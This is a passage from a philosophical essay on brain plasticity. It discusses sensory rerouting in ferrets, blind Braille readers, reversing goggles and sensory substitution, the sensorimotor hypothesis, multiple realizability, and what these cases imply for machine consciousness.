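| Coloured hearing | words to colour area, if they get there | childhood | partly | colour (dominance) |
| Reversing goggles | left and right swapped in front of the eyes | adulthood | yes | disputed |

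The vOICe is not labeled as deference or dominance because its users' experiences can count as both. If a user hears the device and sees a sink, the auditory cortex has deferred, because its activity now accompanies visual experience. But if the sound also activates the visual cortex, that area has dominated, because it still produces visual experience despite its new input. A rule that predicts deference or dominance therefore has to specify which area of cortex it applies to.

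### Two simple rules

Hurley and Noë first consider the rule that rerouting between senses produces deference and rerouting within a sense produces dominance. The ferrets and the Braille readers fit the first half, and the amputees fit the second. Coloured hearing breaks the rule, because words and colours belong to different senses but the colour area seems to dominate. The blind people who saw lights when pins touched their palms also break it.

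A weaker version is only that deference requires rerouting between senses. One clear case of deference within a sense would refute this, and reversing goggles may provide one. The evidence for dominance within a sense is also thin, since it comes from amputees, and signals from the face may never reach the hand area of their cortex. Hurley and Noë add that touching the same point on the face can be felt at different points on the phantom hand over time, which is odd if each patch of cortex always produces the same feeling.

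The other rule is that early rerouting might produce deference, because a young brain has not yet settled which areas go with which experiences, while late rerouting produces dominance. This fits the ferrets and the amputees, but coloured hearing is an exception to this rule too, because it is a case of dominance that usually begins in childhood. Hurley and Noë also considered people born without a limb. If a touch on the face produced a feeling in the missing limb, that would be dominance without any late change, but in 2003 they did not know whether this happened. Researchers have since found at least one such person, though suggestion can produce reports of this kind.

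In a weaker version of this rule, deference requires early rerouting but doesn't always follow from it, so late rerouting should always produce dominance. Testing this requires people who could see for some years and whose visual cortex now responds to touch. Four of the eight Braille readers whom Sadato scanned in 1998 fit this description. They had lost their sight at eight and a half on average, but Sadato's group did not use magnetic pulses to find out what the activity felt like. Cohen's group used pulses on people who had gone blind later, but Braille did not activate their visual cortex, so they could show neither deference nor dominance.

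The tongue-display experiment may have included the missing case. According to Briscoe, three early-blind people and one late-blind person felt tingling on the tongue when a pulse reached the visual cortex. *What brain plasticity reveals about the nature of consciousness*, however, describes the group as blind from birth. If Briscoe is right, a visual cortex that once supported sight produced a feeling of touch after a week of training, which contradicts even the weaker rule. But this is only one person, and the pulse may have caused the feeling by exciting the cortex for touch.

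The same experiment shows that "early" is ambiguous. Most of the participants had been blind since early life but trained long after infancy, so their rerouting was early counted from the blindness and late counted from the training. What the area did before might be a better guide than timing. An area that has served one sense for years may keep the kind of experience that goes with that sense, while an area that has never had its usual input has no such experience to keep. This fits the ferrets and people blind from birth. It also fits coloured hearing, because a synaesthete's colour area has always received signals from the eyes. The late-blind person with the tingling tongue and the person born without a limb would still be exceptions.

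Hurley and Noë say both of their simple rules would be shallow even if true. Knowing that early rerouting leads to deference would help us predict deference, but we would still want to know what about a young brain lets the input determine the experience. They accept that a true rule might provide clues to a deeper explanation.

### The sensorimotor hypothesis

Their own explanation relies on sensorimotor contingencies, the lawful ways in which sensory input changes as a perceiver moves. When you turn your head to the left, everything in view shifts to the right. As you walk towards a house, its image expands, and as you walk round it, its other sides come into view. Blinking interrupts what you see but not what you hear, and a sound gets louder as you approach it but doesn't expand as an image does. Touch, unlike sight and hearing, requires contact, so you learn about an object by pressing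 or stroking it. In Briscoe's example, squeezing a soft sponge produces a different pattern on the skin from squeezing a lump of dry clay.

The argument of Hurley and Noë then has four steps:

1. Each sense has its own pattern of contingencies. Qualities within a sense also differ in this way, but more subtly. For example, you turn your head one way to look at something on your left and the other way to look at something on your right.
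2. Perceivers have a practical grasp of these patterns, and using it is part of what perceptual experience consists in.
3. Rerouting can make an area of cortex part of a different pattern. Activity in a rewired ferret's auditory cortex changes when the animal shuts its eyes.
4. If the subject can explore and master the new arrangement, activity in the area takes on the experiential character that goes with the new pattern.

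Deference therefore needs a systematic change in the pattern and a subject active enough to learn it. Otherwise, Kiverstein and Farina explain, the area's activity "dangles", meaning it is not properly tied to the subject's interaction with the world, and the area keeps its old character. On this view, deference is the normal outcome and dominance is the exception.

Hurley and Noë think this explanation goes deeper than the simple rules. If you learn that activity at the back of the head goes with seeing, you can still ask why it doesn't go with hearing. They think you would be much less tempted to ask this once you knew that the experience stops when you blink and that its objects look bigger as you approach them. Their argument is fairly persuasive for the difference between sight and hearing, but less so for the difference between red and green, because it's hard to think of a way of moving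 that would explain why something looks red.

Prinz objects that a rule such as "you will have this sensation if you make that movement" already mentions a sensation, so it can't explain why the sensation is that one rather than another. Hurley and Noë can avoid this circularity by stating the rules in terms of light on the retina or pressure on the skin, but then they must still explain why mastering rules about light should feel like seeing.

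The hypothesis predicts deference for the ferrets and Braille readers, who control their input by moving. For amputees, it predicts dominance when an examiner strokes their faces, but deference if they stroke their own faces while watching in a mirror. In support, Hurley and Noë cite a patient whose phantom hand had been stuck in a painful position for ten years. Ramachandran placed a mirror so that the reflection of the patient's other hand appeared where the phantom seemed to be. When the patient tried to move both hands, the phantom seemed to move and the pain eased. The case shows that feedback from movement can change a phantom, but it isn't an example of deference because the patient still felt a hand.

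Coloured hearing is harder for them to explain. They suggest that synaesthetic colours may be partly cut off from the brain's usual links between senses. Their evidence is that a letter flashed too briefly to notice can make a synaesthete slower to name another letter, but the flashed letter's synaesthetic colour doesn't make them slower to name colours. However, the colours still depend partly on what the person does. Someone who sees printed letters in colour can make a colour disappear by looking away from the page, and has had years to learn this.

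### Seeing through reversing goggles

Goggles with prisms or mirrors can swap left and right. The optic nerve still runs to the same parts of the brain, so the rerouting happens outside the body, as it does with the tactile devices. At first, the wearer's right hand looks as if it is on the left but still feels as if it is on the right. The scene also seems to swing whenever the wearer moves. *Learning to find spatially reversed sounds* (2020) explains that signals about our own movements normally compensate for the image's shifts on the retina, but fail to with the goggles on.

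If the sensorimotor hypothesis is right, people who learn to act through the goggles should start to see things on the correct side again. James Taylor reported this result in 1962, and Hurley and Noë rely on his account. His subject trained intensively, and the changes depended on which activities the subject had practised. After a lot of cycling, buildings on the left appeared on the left, but the writing on them stayed reversed until the subject had practised reading. During training, the subject sometimes saw two images of a chair, one on the wrong side and a fainter one in its true position.

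Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler reported similar changes at Innsbruck with goggles that turned the world upside down. *The world is upside down* (Sachse, Beermann and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual course. For the first three days, wearers made mistakes such as holding a cup upside down for someone to fill. By the fifth day, things could turn upright when the wearers traced them with their hands. From the sixth day they saw everything upright, and when they took the goggles off, the world looked upside down for a few minutes.

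Charles Harris argued that the wearer's sense of touch and position adapts while vision stays reversed, so the right hand still looks as if it is on the left and starts to feel as if it is there too. The reversed scene then comes to seem normal, much as mirror writing does with practice. Prinz agrees, and compares the wearers to people combing their hair in a mirror, who easily reach for their own heads although the reflection still looks as if it is in front of them. Hurley and Noë doubt that Harris can explain the ghostly second chair. Prinz answers that we form images of what we expect to see next, so someone with the wrong expectations may briefly have two images.

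Hurley and Noë also point out that a wearer whose right hand both looked and felt like the left would put a wedding ring on the wrong hand. To avoid such mistakes, the wearer would need a second illusion that cancelled the first, so that what looked and felt leftward seemed rightward. They predict that the result would be the experience Taylor described, because the wearer's practical abilities would be the same. But this prediction follows from their theory and, as they admit, would be hard to check. They argue more convincingly that there is deference within a sense even if Harris is right, because the cortex for felt position would have changed its character.

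Later experiments give little support to the claim that people whose view is inverted eventually see the world upright again. In the late 1990s, four men in Frankfurt wore inverting prisms or mirrors for six to ten days. They learned to ride a bicycle and find their way through a crowded department store, but none of them reported seeing the world upright. They also judged whether shaded discs looked like bumps or hollows, which depends on whether the top or bottom is brighter. Throughout the experiment, three of them answered as if the discs were upside down, and the fourth became inconsistent from the fifth day. Scans showed no change in the map of the visual field in their early visual areas.

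The disc test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the brain may work out shape from shading at an early stage, using the image as it falls on the retina. The answers might then stay the same even if the scene came to look upright. The men's reports are more direct, although three of the four men were among the researchers. Three of the men wore the kind of mirror used in Innsbruck, long enough that they should have had upright vision. The result doesn't refute Taylor, who used left-right goggles and much more training.

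Sekiyama (2006) describes an experiment in which people wore left-right reversing spectacles for five weeks and judged whether pictures showed a left or a right hand. At first they were nearly always wrong, because the pictures looked reversed. Correct answers returned after three weeks, sooner for the right hand, but never completely. Sekiyama concludes that the participants had gained a new representation of their hands and kept the old one. This is good evidence that the link between the seen and the felt hand can change, but it doesn't show that the whole visual scene reversed.

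A philosopher's report suggests that the choice between "still reversed" and "back to normal" may be too simple. In *Through the inverting glass*, Degenaar (2014) describes wearing left-right reversing goggles for 123 hours before learning to see without conflict where things were. The goggles turn with the head, but the eyes move behind them, so head movements have unfamiliar effects while eye movements have mostly familiar ones. At first, Degenaar's sense of direction differed between head and eye movements. The difference then disappeared abruptly, like the switch in how an ambiguous drawing looks, but the resulting experience was still unlike normal vision.

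There is good evidence that people learn to act through the goggles, but much weaker evidence that their vision returns to normal. *Movement as a Somaesthetic Source of Subjectivity* (2021) therefore goes too far when it still describes the goggles as powerful support for the sensorimotor view.

### Changes inside the brain

Another explanation is that an area produces a new kind of experience when its circuits and connections have changed enough to put it in a new kind of state. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed new connections and a map of orientations. Early-blind people probably have unusually strong links between the areas for touch and vision. In coloured hearing, the colour area keeps its normal input from the eyes and presumably much of its normal circuitry, so this explanation can account for the continued experience of colour more easily than the sensorimotor hypothesis can.

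The important changes may also lie outside the area that receives the new input. Gallagher, in *Molyneux and motor plasticity*, sees good reasons to look for them in areas that control movement and in the visual pathway that guides action. Prinz notes that adapting to prisms involves the cerebellum and parietal cortex, and takes this to support Harris. But Sugita found a change in the primary visual cortex of monkeys that wore left-right reversing prisms for six weeks. Of 119 cells, 43 responded to both sides of the visual field instead of the usual one. These cells had no preference for orientation or direction of movement, so the change may have been a loss of function rather than a useful adaptation.

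The main weakness of the brain-based explanation is that nobody knows which neural properties make an experience visual or tactile. *What brain plasticity reveals about the nature of consciousness* raises this question after rejecting the location of the activity as the answer. Without an answer, a defender can explain any experimental result, by saying that the circuit changed enough in cases of deference and that it didn't in cases of dominance.

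Strictly speaking, this explanation is compatible with the sensorimotor one. Hurley and Noë accept that experience depends wholly on neural states, meaning that two people in a world like ours whose brains matched exactly would have the same experiences. Rerouting can change those states, so deference is consistent with this view. They could also have defended this view by saying that experience depends on the brain, the body and its surroundings together, but they explicitly don't rely on that.

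They deny only that neural states explain why an experience has the character it has. A key's shape determines which lock it opens, so two keys of the same shape open the same lock. But to understand why a key has a notch in a particular place, you have to look at the lock. Similarly, two matching brains might produce the same experience, and we might still have to look at how people move and perceive to understand why that brain activity goes with seeing.

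This concession makes it harder to reject Prinz's view that movement causes changes in experience but isn't part of it. Prinz gives the example of the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes the sound we hear, yet we don't conclude that hearing is partly made of vision. If a matching brain is enough for a matching experience, movement may likewise matter only because of its effects on the brain.

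Hurley and Noë each later defended the bolder view that the physical basis of consciousness extends to the body and its surroundings. Kiverstein and Farina report Andy Clark's objection that plasticity can at best help us say which experience someone is having, and doesn't show what machinery produces it. They accept this objection to the general argument, but think the conscious minds of people using sensory substitution devices do extend beyond the brain.

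### The lines on the palm

Ortiz and colleagues' experiment is a useful test because the training was passive and Hurley and Noë had proposed their hypothesis years before it.

The rule about the senses predicts that the blind participants would feel only touch, but seven of them saw light. The timing rule fits these seven if the rerouting began with the training, but not if it began with the blindness, because six of them had lost their sight by the age of 12. The rule about an area's history fits better, because all seven either had seen in the past or could still perceive some light.

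The sensorimotor hypothesis also predicts the right result. The participants could not affect the lines by moving, so the input to their visual cortex was what Hurley and Noë call "dangling", and activity there should have kept its visual character. But the theory behind the hypothesis doesn't explain why passive touch would look like anything. Hurley and Noë allow that dangling activity can produce a limiting case of perceptual experience. They would then have to explain why that experience is one of light, and the obvious answer is a fact about the brain, namely that earlier sight had shaped the visual cortex.

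Passivity also can't explain why the other 11 blind participants saw nothing. The brain-based explanation explains this better, because their visual cortex did not respond in the same way. But it doesn't easily explain the sighted participants, whose visual cortex seems to have been active even though they saw no light. Their visual cortex must have been in a different state, but the recordings don't show how it differed.

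An experimenter could separate the explanations by asking the seven people to explore raised lines with a fingertip for several months. The input would then change with movement, as it normally does in touch. Hurley and Noë should expect the light to fade and the lines to feel like ordinary touch. If the light remained as vivid, passivity would not explain why the visual cortex had dominated. Any of the seven who read Braille could provide a quicker test by saying whether they see light while reading it.

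## Whether the cortex does a new job in a different kind of tissue

Cases of rewiring and blindness could separate function from tissue in two ways. An area might take on a new job while its tissue stayed much the same, or two areas might do the same job with different kinds of mechanism. Neuroscientists have mostly argued about whether the first ever happens, and philosophers about the second.

### Choosing verbs with the visual cortex

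The neuroscientist Marina Bedny has made one of the boldest claims that the cortex can take on new jobs. In a 2017 passage quoted in *Against cortical reorganisation*, Bedny described human cortical areas at birth as "cognitively pluripotent", meaning "capable of assuming a broad range of unrelated cognitive functions". Biologists call a stem cell pluripotent if it can become almost any type of cell in the body. On Bedny's view, the back of the cortex becomes visual in most people because it receives signals from the eyes, and in a blind child it can take on a quite different function.

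Sight and touch both give us information about shapes and positions, so a visual cortex that helps with Braille may be doing much the same work as before. Language is a better test of whether the cortex can take on an unrelated job, because choosing a word seems to have little in common with detecting an edge. Several groups have linked activity in the primary visual cortex of blind people to their performance on language, arithmetic and memory tasks.

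Amir Amedi's group used magnetic pulses to test whether activity in the visual cortex of blind people matters for language. Nine early-blind people and nine sighted people heard nouns and answered each with a suitable verb, such as "eat" for "apple". The pulses began as soon as the noun ended and lasted half a second. The blind participants got about 10 percent of the verbs wrong with fake pulses and about 16 percent wrong with pulses over the primary visual cortex. Their most common mistakes were in meaning, such as "jump" for "apple". Pulses over the same area made almost no difference to the sighted participants. They made about twice as many errors when the pulses were over a language area at the front of the brain.

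The pulses came too late to stop anyone hearing the noun. But they caused only two or three extra mistakes in 40 nouns, and may have done so by disturbing signals between the visual cortex and the language areas at the front of the brain. Makin and Krakauer object that magnetic stimulation spreads, and that the tasks used to study language and memory in blind people leave too many other explanations open. These are reasons to doubt that the primary visual cortex itself helps to choose verbs. If it does help, it's hard to see which of its usual visual jobs it could be doing.

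### Strengthening what is already there

Makin and Krakauer hold that no part of the cortex is pluripotent at any age. They think an apparent new job is an existing capacity that has become stronger or easier to observe.

Their clearest illustration comes from mice. Each whisker has its own small patch in the cortex for touch, but some cells in each patch also respond to neighbouring whiskers. In 2021, Zeiger and colleagues destroyed the patch for one whisker. According to a long-standing theory of stroke recovery, cells in the surrounding patches should have switched over to that whisker, but the experimenters found no sign of new cells responding to it. Cells that already responded to it became more responsive, but only after the experimenters plucked the other whiskers, so that the mouse had to rely on this one.

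Makin and Krakauer require three things before they will call a change "reorganisation":

1. The area has a new input or, if it controls movement, a new output.
2. The area performs a computation that it doesn't perform in a normal brain.
3. The new input and computation make a difference to behaviour.

The rewired ferrets meet the first condition because of the surgery, and they seem to meet the second because their auditory cortex developed a map of orientations. Makin and Krakauer say that the ferrets fail the third because nobody has shown that they used the map. But the map still developed in tissue that doesn't normally have one, so this failure is a weak basis for denying that young cortex is flexible.

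Their argument about blind people, that the input may not be new, is stronger. If touch signals already reach the visual cortex of sighted people, blindness may only make those signals easier to detect.

### Five days in a blindfold

Merabet, Hamilton and colleagues (2008) tested this idea in *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* by blindfolding sighted adults. Everyone had four to six hours of Braille lessons a day and spent another two hours on games such as tactile dominoes. Half of them wore a blindfold that kept them in complete darkness from Monday morning until Friday afternoon. The others wore one only for the lessons, games and tests, so both groups got the same practice at reading by touch.

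Thirty-two of the participants had brain scans on the first, third and fifth days and again 24 hours after the blindfolds came off. On the fifth day, touch activated the visual cortex more in the blindfolded group than in the other group. This difference was absent on the third day and in the final scan. The experimenters chose the region to analyse because the groups differed there on the fifth day, so the scans alone are not a very strict test.

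The other 15 participants provided better evidence. On the fifth day, repetitive magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex raised the blindfolded group's error rate in recognizing Braille characters from 21 to 29 percent, but hardly changed the other group's. A day after the blindfolds came off, the same stimulation had no effect on either group.

Like Kupers and colleagues, Merabet and colleagues conclude that touch signals travelled along existing connections that vision normally suppresses, because the change appeared and disappeared too quickly for new ones to grow. This supports Makin and Krakauer's argument. The participants also recognized Braille just as well the day after the blindfolds came off, when the stimulation no longer affected their performance. The visual cortex therefore contributed to a task that they could soon do equally well without it.

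Still, these adults had been sighted all their lives, and five days is much shorter than a childhood without sight. Merabet and colleagues suggest that such rapid changes could lead to new connections if the blindness continued. They tested only touch, so their result doesn't explain how the visual cortex could help someone choose a verb. Most of the blindfolded people had vivid visual hallucinations after the first day or two, so their visual systems were still producing visual experience without light.

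Makin and Krakauer add evidence from children born with dense cataracts, some of whom had surgery as late as age 12. The children could make out some things immediately, and they experienced the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal when they lie across converging lines such as railway tracks. If other senses had completely taken over their visual cortex, restoring input from the eyes should have done little. But some light gets through most cataracts, and an area could also gain a new job without losing its old one.

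Research on how the connections form supports neither extreme. *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits* (Guillamón-Vivancos, Aníbal-Martínez and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments carried out mostly in mice. Genes give the thalamic relays for sight, hearing and touch different identities in the embryo. Waves of spontaneous activity in the thalamus then help to lay out the map of the body in the cortex before the animal has any experience of the world, so a newborn's cortex is far from blank. But when experimenters remove the input from a sense organ, its thalamic relay develops gene activity typical of relays that get many of their signals from the cortex, and fibres from the cortex connect to it abnormally. The early wiring therefore favours particular senses but depends partly on input from the sense organs. These findings don't show how many jobs an area of cortex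 could learn once other signals reach it.

### Old jobs with new inputs

An area might keep its usual computation and apply it to signals from another sense. This position falls between Bedny's and the view that nothing important changes.

One part of the visual cortex responds strongly when sighted people look at bodies. In blind people, it responds when they recognize body parts by touch. It has also responded when blind people, after long training, perceived body shapes through a sensory substitution device. The area apparently still processes information about bodies, even when that information doesn't come from the eyes.

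Mattioni and colleagues compared such responses in more detail in 2020. They recorded brain activity while blind people listened to sounds from several categories of natural things and sighted people looked at pictures from the same categories. A computer program then tried to tell apart the activity patterns for each pair of categories. The results showed which categories produced similar patterns in the lower part of the visual cortex and which produced very different ones. These similarities and differences in blind people listening to sounds resembled those in sighted people looking at pictures. The program could also extract some information about the sounds from the visual cortex of sighted listeners, which suggests that blindness had strengthened a response to sound that was already there.

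Deaf cats provide evidence that such an area can matter for behaviour. Meredith and colleagues studied an auditory area that hearing cats use to locate sounds. When they temporarily switched it off on one side by cooling it, hearing cats had trouble locating sounds on the opposite side but could still locate lights. Cats deaf since soon after birth almost completely lost the ability to locate lights on that side. The area seems to help both groups locate things, using sound in hearing cats and light in deaf ones. Some of its cells respond to light even in hearing cats, though fewer than in deaf cats.

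Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect the deaf cats' vision, whereas cooling a visual area abolished their ability to locate lights. Makin and Krakauer go too far in regarding this as conclusive evidence that the auditory cortex cannot replace the early visual cortex, because these cats' visual cortex worked and did not need replacing. The rewired hamsters had no visual cortex, and they could tell patterns apart only while their auditory cortex was intact.

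Whether we can say that an area has kept its computation also depends on how broadly we describe the computation. "Working out where something is" covers locating both a sound and a light, but the two tasks may need different calculations. The brain locates sounds partly by comparing the signals from the two ears, while light from different places lands on different parts of the retina. With a broad enough description, almost any new job can look like an old one. Language would be the hardest job to describe as one the visual cortex already did, so it matters a great deal whether Amedi's result was due to the visual cortex itself.

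Suppose Makin and Krakauer are right and a blind person's visual cortex performs its usual computations on signals from the fingers. If activity there feels like touch, the area's computations alone can't make an experience visual. Functionalists would have to say that the area's inputs and outputs matter too, which most of them already accept. Identity theorists would have to find a physical difference between the tactile and visual activity other than location, since both occur in the same area.

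### Two ways to tell the time

The other way to separate function from tissue is to find one job that different kinds of mechanism perform. Polger and Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, set out a test for this. Two things realize the same mental kind in different ways if they meet four conditions:

1. One science, such as psychology, classifies them as the same kind.
2. Another science, such as neuroscience, classifies them as different kinds.
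3. The features that lead the second science to separate them are among those that lead the first to group them together.
4. The difference between them is more than the ordinary variation among members of one kind.

Godman's review of *The Multiple Realization Book* explains the third condition, the least obvious one, with Polger and Shapiro's example of watches. A mechanical watch gets its energy from a wound spring and regulates it with an escapement, a mechanism that lets a toothed wheel turn one step at a time. A quartz watch uses a battery and a vibrating crystal instead. These parts allow each watch to tell the time, and they are also where the two watches differ. Two watches of different colours fail the third condition, because colour has nothing to do with telling the time. A slightly slow watch differs from an accurate one only in the ordinary way that the fourth condition excludes.

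Polger and Shapiro think the rewired ferrets fail this test because their auditory cortex came to process images much as the visual cortex does, so its mechanism isn't different enough. They also argue that the ferrets' vision isn't the same as normal vision, because the animals did worse at telling visual patterns apart.

Godman finds the second argument too demanding. Psychologists study working memory in people whose memories differ a great deal, and nobody concludes that these people have different psychological capacities. Someone who needs glasses still sees. The ferrets' vision is less acute than that of other ferrets, but it is still the same kind of vision.

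The first argument is better. In a 2008 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Shapiro wrote that the differences in the ferrets' brains "explain nothing more than differences in ferret visual properties". He meant that the rewired cortex resembles the visual cortex in the respects that let the animal see, and that where the two differ, the animal sees less well. His claim fits the general pattern, but nobody has shown that the irregular map, rather than a poorer signal from the eyes, lowers the ferrets' acuity. If the map made no difference to vision, it would be irrelevant, like the colour of the watch, and the ferrets would still fail the test.

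### Is the test too strict?

In *Bird Brains*, Polger and Shapiro apply the same reasoning to birds. Birds hear well without a neocortex, the layered sheet that mammals use for hearing, and have clusters of cells in its place. But the neuroscientist Harvey Karten found that the clusters and the layers have very similar types of cell and connections between them. Polger and Shapiro argue that these are what matter for hearing. If so, layers and clusters are two arrangements of the same mechanism. By this standard, moving a job from one patch of mammalian cortex to another is an even smaller change.

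Mallatt and Feinberg (2021), in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, disagree about the birds and about some of the evidence from plasticity. They argue that consciousness evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (such as octopuses), although physical constraints allow only a few designs. They compare this to drilling through rock for oil, for which only two types of drill bit are practical. Even two designs can be enough for multiple realization. However, their best examples are different groups of animals, whose brains differ much more than two areas of a ferret's cortex do.

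Kenneth Aizawa, in an online exchange with Polger and Shapiro, suggested that the ferrets are the wrong example of plasticity. Ferrets did not evolve to cope with rerouted retinal fibres, so we shouldn't expect their brains to restore normal function. But natural selection would favour keeping other functions constant as the body changes. For example, when you turn your head, a reflex turns your eyes the other way to keep the image steady. As your head grows between infancy and adulthood, the mechanism behind this reflex changes so that its function stays much the same.

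Polger and Shapiro reply that nobody has thought such adjustments prevent scientists from explaining the reflex in terms of neurons, so the adjustments aren't the kind of variation philosophers wanted from multiple realization. Their answer makes the test depend on what multiple realization is supposed to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related complaint from Mazviita Chirimuuta that the test would probably exclude many cases biologists consider important, in which a living system keeps working despite changes in its parts. The reflex doesn't help much with the question about experience, though, because it can work without the person noticing and its adjustments are small changes to one kind of circuit.

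Language after brain damage is more relevant to human minds. In most people, the left hemisphere does more of the language processing, but some children who have a stroke around birth develop normal language using the right. Richardson (2009) argues that reorganization after damage to language gives substantial support to multiple realization. Makin and Krakauer point out that these children use areas on the right that mirror the usual ones on the left, and that these areas are active during language tasks in healthy people too. The new area has much the same structure as the old one and was already doing some of the processing, so the case is closer to using a backup than to doing the same job in a different kind of tissue.

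### Comparing minds and brains at one level of detail

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) complain that philosophers describe minds coarsely and brains finely, and they illustrate this with hunger. If hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food, then humans and octopuses both have it, and their brains obviously differ. But they look for different foods in different ways, so a more detailed description of hunger would separate them too. A less detailed description of their brains might group them together.

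Neuroscientists often describe brains in less detail than they could. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann compared the cortex of 55 species and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Brain-imaging researchers average results across people whose brains differ slightly. These methods would work badly if each brain performed its functions in its own way.

The ferrets show how much the choice of detail, or grain, can matter:

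| Description of the mind | Description of the brain | Apparent result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse: both kinds of ferret see | Coarse: both use sensory cortex with cells tuned to particular angles | same mind, same brain |
| Fine: rewired ferrets have lower acuity | Fine: their map is less regular and has fewer pinwheels | different minds, different brains |
| Coarse: both kinds of ferret see | Fine: the maps differ | same mind, different brains |

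Only the last row looks like multiple realization, and it mixes two levels of detail.

Bechtel and Mundale's advice to use the same level for both is useful but hard to apply exactly. A blog post, *What is “the grain problem”?*, points out that we can describe vision, then colour vision, then three-colour vision, each more specific than the last. It isn't clear what the matching series for the brain would be. A description in terms of cells isn't just a more detailed version of one in terms of areas, so we may have no way to tell when a description of the brain is at the same level as a description of vision.

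Describing mental and physical states at the same grain also doesn't guarantee that their differences will match. Two brains could differ in many small ways that don't affect what their owners think or feel. Bechtel and Mundale suggest that in such cases scientists have usually not described the mental states finely enough. Sometimes that will be true, but if we always gave this answer, no discovery could count as multiple realization. We need independent evidence of a mental difference before we say one exists.

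### Maimon and Hemmo's dilemma

Maimon and Hemmo (2022), in *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, argue that plasticity can't support multiple realization whatever blind people experience. They start from the fact that the visual cortex is active both when a sighted person sees and when a blind person reads Braille. Their argument then has two branches:

1. If the blind reader's experience is of the same kind as seeing, one kind of experience goes with one kind of brain state, so there is no multiple realization.
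2. If the blind reader's experience is of a different kind, the same brain state goes with two kinds of experience. Experience then doesn't depend wholly on the brain.

Most functionalists can't accept the second conclusion, because they believe that mental states supervene on physical ones, meaning there can be no mental difference without a physical one. Maimon and Hemmo therefore think that either conclusion is a problem for functionalists, and they apply the same argument to blind people who use The vOICe or find their way by echoes.

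"The visual cortex is active" is a very coarse description. Two people can both have an active visual cortex while different cells fire, at different times, under the influence of different parts of the brain. When Ortiz and colleagues presented lines to people's palms, activity in areas that included the visual cortex came with sensations of light in some blind participants but not in the sighted ones. If "visual cortex active" captured everything relevant about the brain, that result alone would show that experience doesn't depend on the brain. It is much more likely that the participants' brains were in different states.

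The second branch therefore fails. A blind reader may feel touch where a sighted person would see light, and differences between their brains may explain this. Supervenience requires some physical difference between them, and there are plenty of candidates. Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, explains that one area can contribute differently when it works with different sets of other areas. "Visual cortex" names a part of the brain, and the name doesn't make everything that happens there vision.

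The first branch has the same weakness. Even if a user of The vOICe does see a sink, activity in the visual cortex doesn't establish that the mechanism is the same as in ordinary sight, since different mechanisms can produce the same result. Experimenters would need to compare the patterns of activity, as Mattioni and colleagues did for categories of objects.

Maimon and Hemmo also stress that the blindfolded people already had the connections that carried touch signals to their visual cortex, which is good evidence that no new mechanism grew. But a connection that vision suppresses is in a different state from one that is carrying signals, even if the fibres are the same, so an identity theorist needs more than shared wiring.

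Maimon and Hemmo have a more careful version of their view, in which they compare mental states with the temperature of a gas. Temperature is the average kinetic energy of the gas's molecules, so two samples can have very different arrangements of molecules and still share this physical feature. Similarly, all visual experiences might share some physical feature, even in brains that otherwise differ. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the feature can't be activity in the visual cortex, since that can also accompany experiences of touch. Maimon and Hemmo leave it to neuroscientists to find the right feature. Until someone does, plasticity is compatible with their theory but gives it little support.

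### What functionalists can say

If the blind reader's experience differs from the sighted person's, functionalists can explain the difference by the different roles that visual cortex plays in the two people. They can also agree that both experiences depend on the brain, because different roles require different connections or patterns of firing.

Functionalists also don't need to find multiple realization in human brains. Functionalism could be true even if every actual creature carried out each functional role in the same way. Bechtel and Mundale themselves deny that functionalism must be false if multiple realization is. But without multiple realization, functionalists would lose one of their main arguments against the identity theory.

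A functionalist can ask the identity theorist what makes two pieces of tissue alike. The features that the ferrets' auditory cortex shares with visual cortex, such as cells tuned to particular angles, are partly functional, and neuroscientists use similar features to divide the brain into areas. Bechtel and Mundale mention a map of 32 visual areas in the macaque, based largely on the areas' connections and on how each one represents the visual field.

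Identity theorists can correctly answer that connections and firing patterns are physical features of the brain, but then the same evidence supports both descriptions of the ferrets. As the auditory cortex began to do more of what a visual cortex does, it also became physically more like one. To separate the two theories, experimenters would need an area that supports vision as well as the visual cortex does but with a clearly different kind of circuit. The rewired auditory cortex supports poorer vision, and its circuit is not clearly different.

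## What the brain cases allow us to conclude about silicon

If an animal can see without its visual cortex, perhaps something could see without a brain at all, as long as it did the same work. This argument from plasticity to machines is easier to check with its steps numbered:

1. When an area of cortex takes on a new function, activity there sometimes takes on the experiential character that goes with that function.
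2. So the character of an experience depends on the function and not on which area of cortex performs it.
3. If the area doesn't matter, the material doesn't matter either, so the function need not run on living neurons.
4. A silicon system could perform the same function.
5. So a silicon system could have the same experience.

Steps 1 and 2 depend on disputed evidence. Researchers infer deference from a few blind people's reports of touch and from the ferrets' choice of spout. The ferrets' auditory cortex also changed physically as it took on its new function. But the argument has bigger problems even if both steps are right.

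### From one area of cortex to any material

Step 3 goes beyond what the experiments tested. They vary the area of cortex, but all of them involve living neurons, with their chemistry and metabolism, in a subject who was presumably conscious already. Similarly, a cook who gets the same cake from three gas ovens has learned that it doesn't matter which gas oven they use, but not whether a microwave would do.

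The few experiments that have changed the material, such as those with rat neurons, cochlear implants and the electronic neuron in a lobster circuit, don't fill this gap, because they either relied on a living brain or used a circuit that probably produces no experience.

*In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) offers a useful way to sort this evidence. Philosophers have linked consciousness to biology in many ways, for example by claiming that every experience is identical with a biological state. Saad points out that someone could reject that claim and still think that machines can't be conscious. The claim that matters most for AI is Saad's "biological requirement", which is roughly that, given our laws of nature, anything that has experiences must have biological states.

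Much of what scientists discover about human consciousness doesn't bear directly on this requirement. Saad's simplest example is the discovery that human consciousness depends on the brain rather than the heart. Even a perfect correlation between an experience and one kind of neural state in humans wouldn't settle whether the requirement holds. The neural state would also have a function, and the experience might depend on that function instead. A machine might also be conscious because of silicon states that no human could be in.

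The ferrets, the Braille readers and the users of tactile devices all had biological states, so their cases don't test the biological requirement. This would be true even if every case had been one of dominance.

### An example with invented numbers

Probabilities make the same problem easier to see. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose someone considers three hypotheses and gives each a probability of one third:

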